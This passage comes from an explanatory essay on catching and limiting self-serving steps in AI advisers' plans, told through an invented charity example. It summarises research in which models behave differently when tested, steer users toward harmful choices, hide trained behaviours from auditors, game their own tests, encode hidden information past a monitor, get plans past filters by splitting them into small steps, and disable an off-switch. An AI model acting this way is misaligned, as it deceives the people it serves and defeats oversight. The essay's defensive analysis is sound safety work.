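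Consistent answers can have a bad cause too. Migliarini and colleagues call a low Self-Preservation Rate necessary but not sufficient for rational advice, because a model may reach it either by weighing the evidence or by giving way to any challenger, and their benchmark can't distinguish the two. A charity whose adviser always gave way might replace a good service with a worse one.

The adviser might also recognise the test. When the researchers added the words "This is an evaluation" to the prompt, the rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the rate for the version without reasoning barely changed. The fall may be noise, since the reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 points between runs. But if it is real, a director who asks the same question repeatedly with different beneficiaries might see the adviser behave better than it usually does.

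Migliarini and colleagues also ask developers not to use the benchmark as a training objective, because they expect that training a model to lower its rate would hide the behaviour without removing its cause.

### Matched comparison: checking against outside data

Trabelsi and colleagues compared models' estimates with visa applications and college records. The director could ask the health ministry and other charities for records of vaccination campaigns that began with similar coverage and budgets. The records would show what each campaign spent per additional child, how much it held in reserve and whether it reached its target. The main advantage of this test is that these figures don't come from a model.

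Suppose 26 of 40 comparable campaigns with about $1 million each reached their targets, which is 65%. An adviser that gives a similar campaigner a 30% chance unless she raises $5 million would need to justify that estimate. But with only 40 campaigns, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 80%. That is enough data to identify a wildly wrong estimate, but not to distinguish a plan with a 66% chance from one with a 70% chance. Doing that reliably would take about 2,100 campaigns for each plan.

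The records may also share the adviser's faults. If charities hold large reserves because consultants always recommend them, an adviser with the same habit will match the records. Charities may be slower to publish failures than successes, which would make campaigns look easier than they were. And if the director asks the adviser to find the comparable campaigns, the estimates again depend on the adviser.

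Some goals, such as the laboratory's aim of whole-brain emulation within five years, have no earlier successes to compare a plan with.

### When most alarms are false

If a company or regulator ran such tests automatically on every plan an adviser writes, even a fairly good detector could produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 plans contain an unneeded step. The detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other plans.

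| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with an unneeded step | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other plans | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms (15.5%) are right, even though the detector catches most of the unsound plans. There are 49 sound plans for every unsound one, so even a small error rate on the sound plans can produce more false alarms than correct ones. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1.8% of the sound plans.

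Running a second test on the 116 flagged plans would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. With the same error rates, about 16 correct alarms and 10 false ones would remain, so 62% of the remaining alarms would be correct. If one model runs both tests and repeats its mistakes, the figure stays at 15.5%. This is a practical reason to combine tests that use different information, such as the adviser's amounts and the ministry's records.

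The result also depends on the invented assumption that 20 of the 1,000 plans have an unneeded step. If 200 did, the same detector would be right in 180 of 260 alarms, or 69%. Oversized reserves may be common enough to make the true figure much higher than 20. Advice included because it benefits the adviser may be much rarer.

### How well judges agree

Detecting unneeded steps also requires deciding what counts as unneeded, and researchers often have a language model decide. Alparslan and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each judge the answers that OLMo-3 gave at 16 points in its training. The two judges agreed on 68.75% of the labels on average. Agreement was 55.26% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, where GPT-4o flagged the most answers, and 88.16% for the final release.

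Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the final answers were easier to classify. They recommend that people check a sample of the labels, and they warn against relying on the absolute rates.

Their published figures suggest a less reassuring explanation. GPT-4o flagged 9 of the 76 answers from the final release, so a second judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with it on the other 67, or 88.16%. At step 200, GPT-4o flagged 35 answers, so a judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with it on 41, while Gemini agreed on 42. Over all 16 versions, a judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with GPT-4o about 68.3% of the time, almost the same as the reported average.

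The scores behind the labels are also consistent with Gemini having given nearly every answer a zero. GPT-4o's average score equaled the average difference between the two judges' scores, at 0.303 for the version trained only on sample conversations and 0.224 for the final release. Gemini may have applied a much stricter standard, or the researchers' program may have recorded its scores incorrectly.

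Agreement rose at the end of training mainly because GPT-4o flagged fewer answers, and Gemini's labels barely support the rise and fall that GPT-4o found. Percentage agreement is a poor measure when the thing being judged is rare. A detector that never flagged any of the 1,000 invented plans would be right about 98% of them.

The judge's instructions matter as well. Alparslan and colleagues told the judge to look for unintended intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, "that were not explicitly requested". The director asked for children to be vaccinated and never mentioned fundraising, so a judge following these instructions could flag the $900,000 as readily as the $5 million. To tell the two apart, it would need the number of children, the cost per child, and an instruction to check the plan's fundraising against them.

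### What people notice by themselves

Most clients will run no tests and will rely on noticing that something is wrong. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works when an adviser has a hidden aim. Each of their 233 participants considered three invented problems, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional difficulties, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each problem had four possible solutions, one designed to be the best and three to be harmful.

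Participants rated the solutions, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. The researchers told the model to be neutral and helpful with one group. With another, they promised it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best option. With a third group, the model had the same points system and a list of psychological tactics.

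Among people choosing purchases, 61.4% of decisions shifted towards a harmful option when the model had a hidden aim, 59.6% when it also had the list of tactics, and 28.3% when it was neutral. For the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The harmful shifts include moves from one harmful option to another, and nobody's own money was at stake. But one of the harmful purchases was similar to an unneeded renewal. It was cheap at first and met the buyer's needs, but its subscription fees eventually exceeded the budget.

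In their comments on the purchases, 13.2% of participants whose model had a hidden aim mentioned signs of it, as did 28.9% of those whose model also had the tactics and nobody in the neutral group. The researchers hadn't asked about hidden motives, so more people may have been suspicious without saying so. The tactics seem to have made the hidden aim easier to notice without making the model more persuasive.

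These participants made few false accusations and missed most of the real cases, the opposite of the invented detector's pattern. If a charity director is like them, her suspicions are worth taking seriously, but a lack of suspicion means very little.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 2,012 eBook readers chose a book to keep from a real catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or one of five leading language models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the model to persuade people to choose those books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page that ranked the sponsored books near the top.

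Only 22.3% of the people the model was persuading noticed any bias. Of the books that those who noticed named as promoted, 80.1% were in fact sponsored, so the main difficulty was becoming suspicious at all. When the researchers told the model to hide its intentions, only 14.6% noticed, but the model was also less persuasive, and 40.7% chose a sponsored book.

Warning people and labelling the sponsored books helped them identify those books but didn't significantly change their choices, and 55.5% still picked a sponsored book. A note such as "this adviser's maker earns money from renewals" may therefore help the director less than hoped.

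In both experiments, the researchers told the model to steer people. A habit picked up in training would probably be harder to notice because the model wouldn't be pushing people, but it might be easier to resist for the same reason.

Salvi and colleagues could detect the steering easily because they had chosen the sponsored books at random. Without any influence from the model, people would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time. They did so 61.2% of the time, which made the steering clear even though most individuals couldn't detect it in their own conversations. Unneeded renewals could be detected in the same way. A regulator with 1,000 plans could compare how often an adviser recommends renewal when renewal benefits the adviser and when it doesn't, and show a bias without knowing which plans it had affected.

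A second model could also watch the conversation and warn the user. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested this with 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics at set points. Participants were asked to flag manipulative replies, and 80% flagged none. When the monitor warned people in real time, they followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% without a monitor. The warned participants were still not significantly better at recognising manipulation.

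Still, they followed more than half of the bad advice, and each group had only about 30 people. Warnings also do harm if most of them are wrong. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which faulty monitors led people away from accurate information, and research showing that people get used to repeated warnings. With the invented detector, 98 of the 116 warnings would be about sound plans, and some directors might respond by giving up money their charities needed.

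### Auditing the adviser

Auditors could examine the model that wrote the plans for hidden tendencies, instead of checking the plans one by one. If they found that the model tends to promote itself, the director would have reason to recheck every step that benefits it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built on this by training 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and using another language model as the investigator so that they could repeat the audit many times. The behaviours include subtly promoting itself when summarising information and secretly wanting users to become attached. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours when asked.

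The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to a model much as a customer would. It then made ten guesses, and at least one was right in 35.5% of audits, which counted as successes. The highest success rate, 58.0%, came with a tool that used another model to write many varied text openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped in some cases, but none did as well overall.

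Self-promotion and emotional bonding were among the easier behaviours to find because the models showed them in ordinary answers. Continued-use advice may also be easier to find, since it can influence people only if a model includes it in its answers.

The success rates depend heavily on how the researchers trained the models. The investigator often found behaviours taught through written descriptions of the model. When the researchers used examples of the behaviour instead, and then trained the model more thoroughly against confessing, the average success rate across the tools was only 22.2%. Nobody knows which kind of model is more like a commercial adviser that picked up a tendency by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

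The benchmark also can't show how often an audit would wrongly flag a model with no planted behaviour, because every model in it has one. Getting one guess right out of ten is a low standard, and a regulator would have to find out which guess was right. Some of the tools also produced false leads. One, meant to make models more honest, often led them to report faults they didn't have, and lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Another gave the investigator summaries of conversations designed to bring out alarming behaviour. Investigators who read them often looked for self-preservation, which they almost never did otherwise.

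Behaviours that appear only under certain conditions were harder to find. One model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by ordinary questioning, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. It succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model when it had a tool that made the model write the users' messages as well as its own. The users the model invented said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew to try claiming the same. Similarly, an auditor who tested the director's adviser with invented charities could miss a tendency that appears only when a customer's contract is about to expire.

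## Filtering: removing such steps, or choosing plans differently

The company that supplies the charity director's adviser could use a detector to filter plans before she sees them. The software would reject any flagged plan and have the adviser write a new one. When unneeded steps are rare, most alarms are false, so the filter would reject some sound plans, but the replacements would usually be sound too.

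The number of bad plans that reach the user depends on how many times the adviser tries. Suppose the filter misses 5% of plans that contain an unneeded step, and 20 of every 1,000 plans contain one. If the adviser writes one plan per request, a bad plan gets through in about one of every 1,000 requests. Now suppose the adviser puts an unneeded step in every plan and keeps proposing plans until one passes. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the probability that a plan passes within 100 tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

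| Attempts | Filter misses 5% | Filter misses 1% | Filter misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

To keep the chance below 5% over 100 attempts, the filter could miss only about one bad plan in 2,000.

How much repeated attempts help an adviser depends heavily on how independent they are. A filter that compares the fundraising total with an outside cost estimate will reject a $5 million reserve however the adviser words it, so the hundredth attempt does no better than the first. If the filter is a language model that judges how convincing the plan sounds, each rewording gives the plan another chance to pass. An adviser that learns why its earlier plans failed could succeed more often than independent attempts would.

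*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case in which a changed prompt raised a system's score for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had copied the right vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier work found that using several scoring models together reduces the problem of high scores for poor answers but does not eliminate it.

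Searching against an imperfect score doesn't always do harm. If a scorer overrates every plan by the same amount, the ranking stays correct, and a longer search still finds better plans. *Optimizing the Score* points out that the harm comes when the scorer's errors favour particular kinds of answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways an answer's true quality can change as the search for a high score intensifies. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise to a threshold and then fall. If the director's filter overrates plans with large reserves, a short search may improve her plan by weeding out careless ones, while a long search may mostly find plans that hold them.

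### Ordinary-looking steps

An adviser could also get a large aim past a filter by splitting it into smaller ones. Suppose the filter flags any fund above $1 million. The plan could present the unneeded $4.1 million of the $5 million reserve as ten funds of $410,000 each, for purposes such as vehicle repairs, staff sickness and exchange rates, and each fund would look like something a careful charity would have.

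A filter that adds up the whole plan would catch this, but it would miss the same ten funds spread across ten plans over three years unless it kept a record of the earlier plans. Continued use can be split up just as easily. A free trial, a pilot in two districts, a period of parallel running and an extension until the new analyst arrives could add up to a three-year contract that nobody proposed.

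Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define a version of this problem in training in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper. They call it multi-step reward hacking: a system earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. They consider this harder to detect than a single bad action, partly because an early step can undermine the checks on later ones.

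### Who does the searching

A good objection to the 99.4% figure is that it assumes an adviser that wants a particular step, or at least keeps producing it, and tries again until it succeeds. An adviser that recommends reserves because consultants do will write its plan once. The filter will catch most of the bad plans, the ones that get through will be accidents, and nothing will push their number up. On this view, we should avoid building an adviser that looks for ways past the filter.

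However, the search can happen outside the adviser. A director who dislikes a rejection may keep asking for new plans until one passes. A company may test ten versions of its model and keep the one with the fewest rejections. Most importantly, the company may use the filter's verdicts as rewards in training, where reinforcement learning tries a very large number of answers.

Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make money on a computer and discovers ransomware. A simple scanner on outgoing code would probably catch it, but if the developers then trained the agent against the scanner, it might learn to compress the malicious code to avoid detection. They compare this to a weak dose of antibiotics, which selects for resistant bacteria. A filter is therefore more useful if the company doesn't use its results to train the adviser or to choose between versions of it. The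 number of rejections then also remains a fair measure of how often the adviser writes plans the filter is meant to catch.

Because these searches are hard to rule out, researchers have proposed changing how a system chooses plans, so that it either is unlikely to come up with bad ones or gains nothing from them.

### Drawing at random from good plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the search itself with a method she called a quantilizer. A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution, such as all the plans that people might write, weighted by how likely people are to write them (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It ranks the plans by score, keeps the best fraction q, and draws one at random.

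Suppose the director's trusted set has 10,000 equally likely plans, and one of them is harmful in a way the score doesn't capture. With q at 1%, the quantilizer keeps the 100 highest-scoring plans. Even if the harmful plan is one of them, the quantilizer picks it only 1% of the time. An adviser that always took the highest-scoring plan would pick the harmful one every time if it scored highest.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the general rule:

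chance of choosing a plan ≤ (its chance in the trusted distribution) / q

The same factor limits the expected harm. A quantilizer with q at 10% does at most 10 times as much harm on average as drawing from the trusted distribution, and one with q at 1% does at most 100 times as much. A smaller q gives better scores but a weaker guarantee. No other method that raises each plan's chance of being chosen by at most the same factor gets a higher expected score.

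A common way of using language models already comes close to this. If an adviser writes 100 plans and submits the one with the best score, a plan that it writes once in 10,000 attempts has just under a 1% chance of appearing. The number of plans written limits this chance, as q does. The filter above did so badly because the adviser in that example wrote only bad plans, and no way of choosing among them could help.

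Quantilizers have the same weakness when people's own plans contain the step. Suppose 30% of trusted plans include an oversized reserve. Dividing 30% by 1% gives an upper limit of 3,000%, which restricts nothing. If plans with oversized reserves score higher, all 100 plans that the quantilizer keeps may include one. In general, any step that appears in more than a fraction q of the trusted plans could appear in every plan that the quantilizer chooses from.

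MIRI's example of a benefit depends on this condition, since a quantilizer would be less likely to seize resources if the trusted distribution made such plans bizarre. Killing the opposition is bizarre by the standards of human plans, but a generous reserve and a further consulting contract are not, so a quantilizer could still recommend them. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* describes the requirement in terms of a teacher, who may forget to mention a possible failure but must not often make that mistake himself. Consultants who end every report by proposing another engagement do not meet this requirement.

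A quantilizer also fails when almost no trusted plan solves the task. Suppose one in a million plans by competent people would give the laboratory whole-brain emulation within five years. With q at 1%, a quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a plan that works, because the limit on harmful plans applies equally to rare good ones. Lowering q to two in a million would raise the maximum chance of success to 50%, but then a harmful plan that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the trusted set could be chosen every time.

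Repeated use weakens the guarantee too. If the director consults a quantilizer every month for three years, and each draw has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful plan is about 30%. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, each with a faulty score. In one, the aim was to drive a car to the finish quickly, but the score rewarded moving to the right, and a system that maximised the score parked on the right-hand hill. The quantilizers beat such maximisers in all three games. Compared with a system that imitated human players, one quantilizer, with q at 1%, was substantially better at making a one-legged figure hop, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two games. These results are mixed, although the paper's abstract describes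 quantilization as beating the baselines. Carey also found that the theoretical guarantee holds only if the score's errors are mainly overestimates. If some plans could be far better than their scores, imitation or full optimisation may have the better guarantee.

In practice the trusted set would probably be a model of what people write, which differs from the people themselves. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this gap for a related method, which trains a system with a penalty for straying from a model that imitates trusted humans. In a new situation, a cautious imitator can't rule out actions that the humans would never take, so it gives them a small probability, which a system seeking reward can exploit. More data on the humans hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues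 found evidence of a weak version of this problem in an actual language model, and call the results bad but not catastrophic.

Suppose no vaccination expert would ever propose closing the maternity wards during an outbreak of a new disease, but a model of experts whose training data includes no such outbreak gives that plan a probability of 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with q set to 1% may then choose it 1% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though nobody can yet compute their version.

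### Penalising changes in what the charity could do

Quantilizers ignore what a plan does and consider only how unusual it is. An impact penalty looks at the effects. In attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, a system loses reward for changing how well it could pursue other goals. The rule is:

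penalised reward = R(s, a) − λ × [Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|] / [Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)]

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. Each Qᵢ is the most reward the system could collect if it had some other goal i, either after taking the action or after doing nothing for one step. The fraction is the relative change in its ability to pursue these other goals, and λ sets how much that change matters. The absolute value bars make gains count as much as losses.

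This penalty directly targets convergent subgoals. For the charity, suppose the other goals are providing malaria nets, wells and school meals. The next table uses the chances of reaching 95% vaccination from the earlier example, and its other figures are also invented. Raising $5 million would make the charity much better able to achieve every goal, so that step gets a large penalty.

| Step | Chance of 95% vaccination | Chance of success at each other goal | Relative change | Score with λ = 0.5 | Score with λ = 1.5 |
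|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise nothing | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Raise $900,000 for general use | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Raise $5 million for general use | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.50 | −0.04 | −1.54 |
| Raise $900,000 for measles only | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With λ at 0.5, the penalty rules out the $5 million reserve. It also lowers the score of raising the $900,000 that the charity needs by 0.15, though that plan still scores higher than raising nothing. With λ at 1.5, the adviser ranks raising nothing above raising $900,000 for general use, and the chance of vaccinating enough children falls by 40 percentage points. The penalty applies to both needed and unneeded funds because both make the charity more able to do other things.

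It can distinguish general money from earmarked money, and would favour a grant that pays only for measles. That seems a sensible default if such a grant is available. The ministry's trust is harder to restrict to one purpose, because officials who open their clinics to measles teams will probably also listen to the charity about wells.

The penalty is a bigger obstacle to goals that need enormous resources. Suppose the money for brain emulation would raise the laboratory's chance of success in each of its other possible projects from 1% to 26%. The relative change is then 25, and a λ of 0.04 would cancel the reward of even a plan certain to work.

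Turner and colleagues penalised gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would let a system resist shutdown. If people will shut a system down unless it acts, avoiding shutdown increases its abilities compared with doing nothing. In one of their five small grid worlds, a system penalised only for losses disabled its off-switch, while a system using the full method left the switch alone. The full method also got the best result in the other four worlds, which involved a crate, a person, a vase and a moving pallet. The system's other goals were random, and five of them were enough to prevent some side effects, although nobody had specified what counted as a side effect. In these worlds, a λ above 1 stopped the system from ever finishing, because finishing ended the episode and so destroyed all its other abilities at once.

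When the plans come from an adviser, someone must also decide whose abilities the rule counts. If it counts the adviser's, then letting the contract lapse is the "nothing" option, and the rule penalizes renewal but not a $5 million reserve, unless some of the reserve goes to the adviser. If it counts the charity's, the rule penalizes the reserve, and it penalizes renewal only to the extent that renewal helps the charity. A company worried about both kinds of subgoal would need both penalties. If safe births were included among the charity's other goals, the rule would also penalize a plan that took nurses from the maternity wards.

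Splitting a large aim into steps avoids part of the penalty, because each step's penalty is relative to the charity's abilities at the time, which grow as the money comes in. In the example, raising the chance of success at each other goal from 0.20 to 0.50 at once is a relative change of 1.50, while the relative changes from ten equal steps add up to about 0.96.

Nobody knows the figures for a charity's other prospects, so the adviser or another model would have to estimate them. It isn't obvious how to choose λ either. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it while the system is in use, in a way that bounds the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That requires someone to recognise those outcomes soon enough to adjust λ, and the director wouldn't learn her outcome for three years.

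### Approving each step on its own

A company could also remove the reward for setting things up. Farquhar and colleagues call their method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action with the highest sum of

reward now + all the rewards expected later

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + the overseer's approval of this step

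In MONA, the approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful a step will be later, made without seeing how the step turns out. The overseer may be a person, a model or a research team. The system can still learn to make long-term plans, as long as the overseer can see why each step makes sense. A step earns nothing if its only benefit is a payoff that the overseer didn't foresee. Earlier proposals to score each of an Oracle's answers separately also give the Oracle no incentive to influence later answers, and MONA adds an overseer who judges each step's later usefulness.

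Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks.

In the coding task, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its reward for the program depended on passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its reward went up, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

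In the loan task, the model rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally, but described the same finances more doubtfully when the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English". The monitor didn't detect this. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality.

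This is an example of information getting past a filter, but the filter doesn't seem to have caused it. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid nationality in the tone because it was rewarded for correct loan decisions.

The third environment was a grid in which a system pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game after one box, but a system that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. The system trained in the ordinary way cheated 91.5% of the time, while the one trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

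That system had an ideal overseer, however. Heath replaced the overseer with one that had learned from examples to predict good and bad behaviour, which is closer to what a company could build. He saw no cheating, but the best system behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. He had trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the failure may be due more to the short training than to learned approval.

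MONA's main drawback is lower performance, because a system can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in one game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. They expected MONA to rule out most such moves, and in 2025 they didn't recommend it for the systems of the day. When they loosened the approval by basing it on how a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the new model again learned to hide nationality in the tone.

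An overseer is unlikely to reject many useful steps in a vaccination plan, since experienced people can judge most steps in advance. No one has that experience with brain emulation, so the overseer may reject the steps that would work.

Training an adviser this way would remove the incentive to propose a free trial in January because it leads to a contract in June. But if the overseer believes that trials and contracts help, they would still approve each step. MONA also can't prevent an undesired step that is rewarded immediately, such as flattering the overseer. If the adviser writes the whole three-year plan in one answer, that counts as a single step, so MONA would offer no protection within the plan. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. The director's supplier could have the adviser propose one decision at a time, such as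 how much to raise in the first year, and ask vaccination experts to rate each proposal before anyone knows how it worked out.

### Limits in the question

The director can't control how a company trains its adviser, but she can change her request. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine asking an AI system for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. The researchers would welcome a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not one that spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the natural world. Taylor and colleagues report that the obvious fix, asking for a cure "without doing anything drastic", is hard to turn into a formula because simple attempts usually reward something unintended.

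A language model doesn't need the formula, since it has learned roughly what people mean by "drastic". The director can't see exactly what the model counts as drastic, but she can check a number, a date or a named exclusion. She might ask for a plan that raises no more than $900,000, ends in two years or doesn't rely on the adviser after delivery. Current models probably respect such limits fairly well, since Hoscilowicz found few flagged answers after adding one sentence that forbade instrumental behavior.

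Limits leave the adviser fewer plans to choose from, so the best remaining plan can't be better than the best plan without limits. In the next table, the first two chances come from the earlier example, and the others are invented.

| Limit in the question | Chance of success of the best plan | Cost of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | |
| Raise no more than $900,000 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| No use of the adviser after delivery | 0.69 | 0.02 |
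| Finish within two years | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| All of these | 0.45 | 0.26 |

The budget limit hardly reduces the plan's value, because the extra $4.1 million was barely helping. The end date reduces it a lot, because nurses take time to reach remote villages. Together the limits reduce it by 0.26, more than the 0.19 total of their separate effects, because the charity would have to train its own analysts while also vaccinating faster and without extra money.

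A limit harms the charity most when it can't get the same benefit another way. A ban on using the adviser, for example, does much more harm if the nearest analyst is in another country than if two members of staff can learn to read the data. As before, the director would do well to get estimates of this harm from someone other than the adviser.

Each limit also covers only what it names. With the budget in place, the best remaining plan may have a partner charity hold the reserve. If the director rules out plans that rely on the adviser, the best one left may rely on another product from the same company. This can happen without anyone intending to evade the limits, because the adviser recommends the best plan that their wording allows. She could add a limit for each new case, but an end date covers many at once, because money and influence that would be useful only in the fifth year add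 nothing to a plan that ends in the second.

The laboratory might set a budget of $10 million, under which no plan for brain emulation has a real chance of success. If the adviser reports this, the laboratory can raise the budget to a figure that its board has discussed or give up the five-year target.
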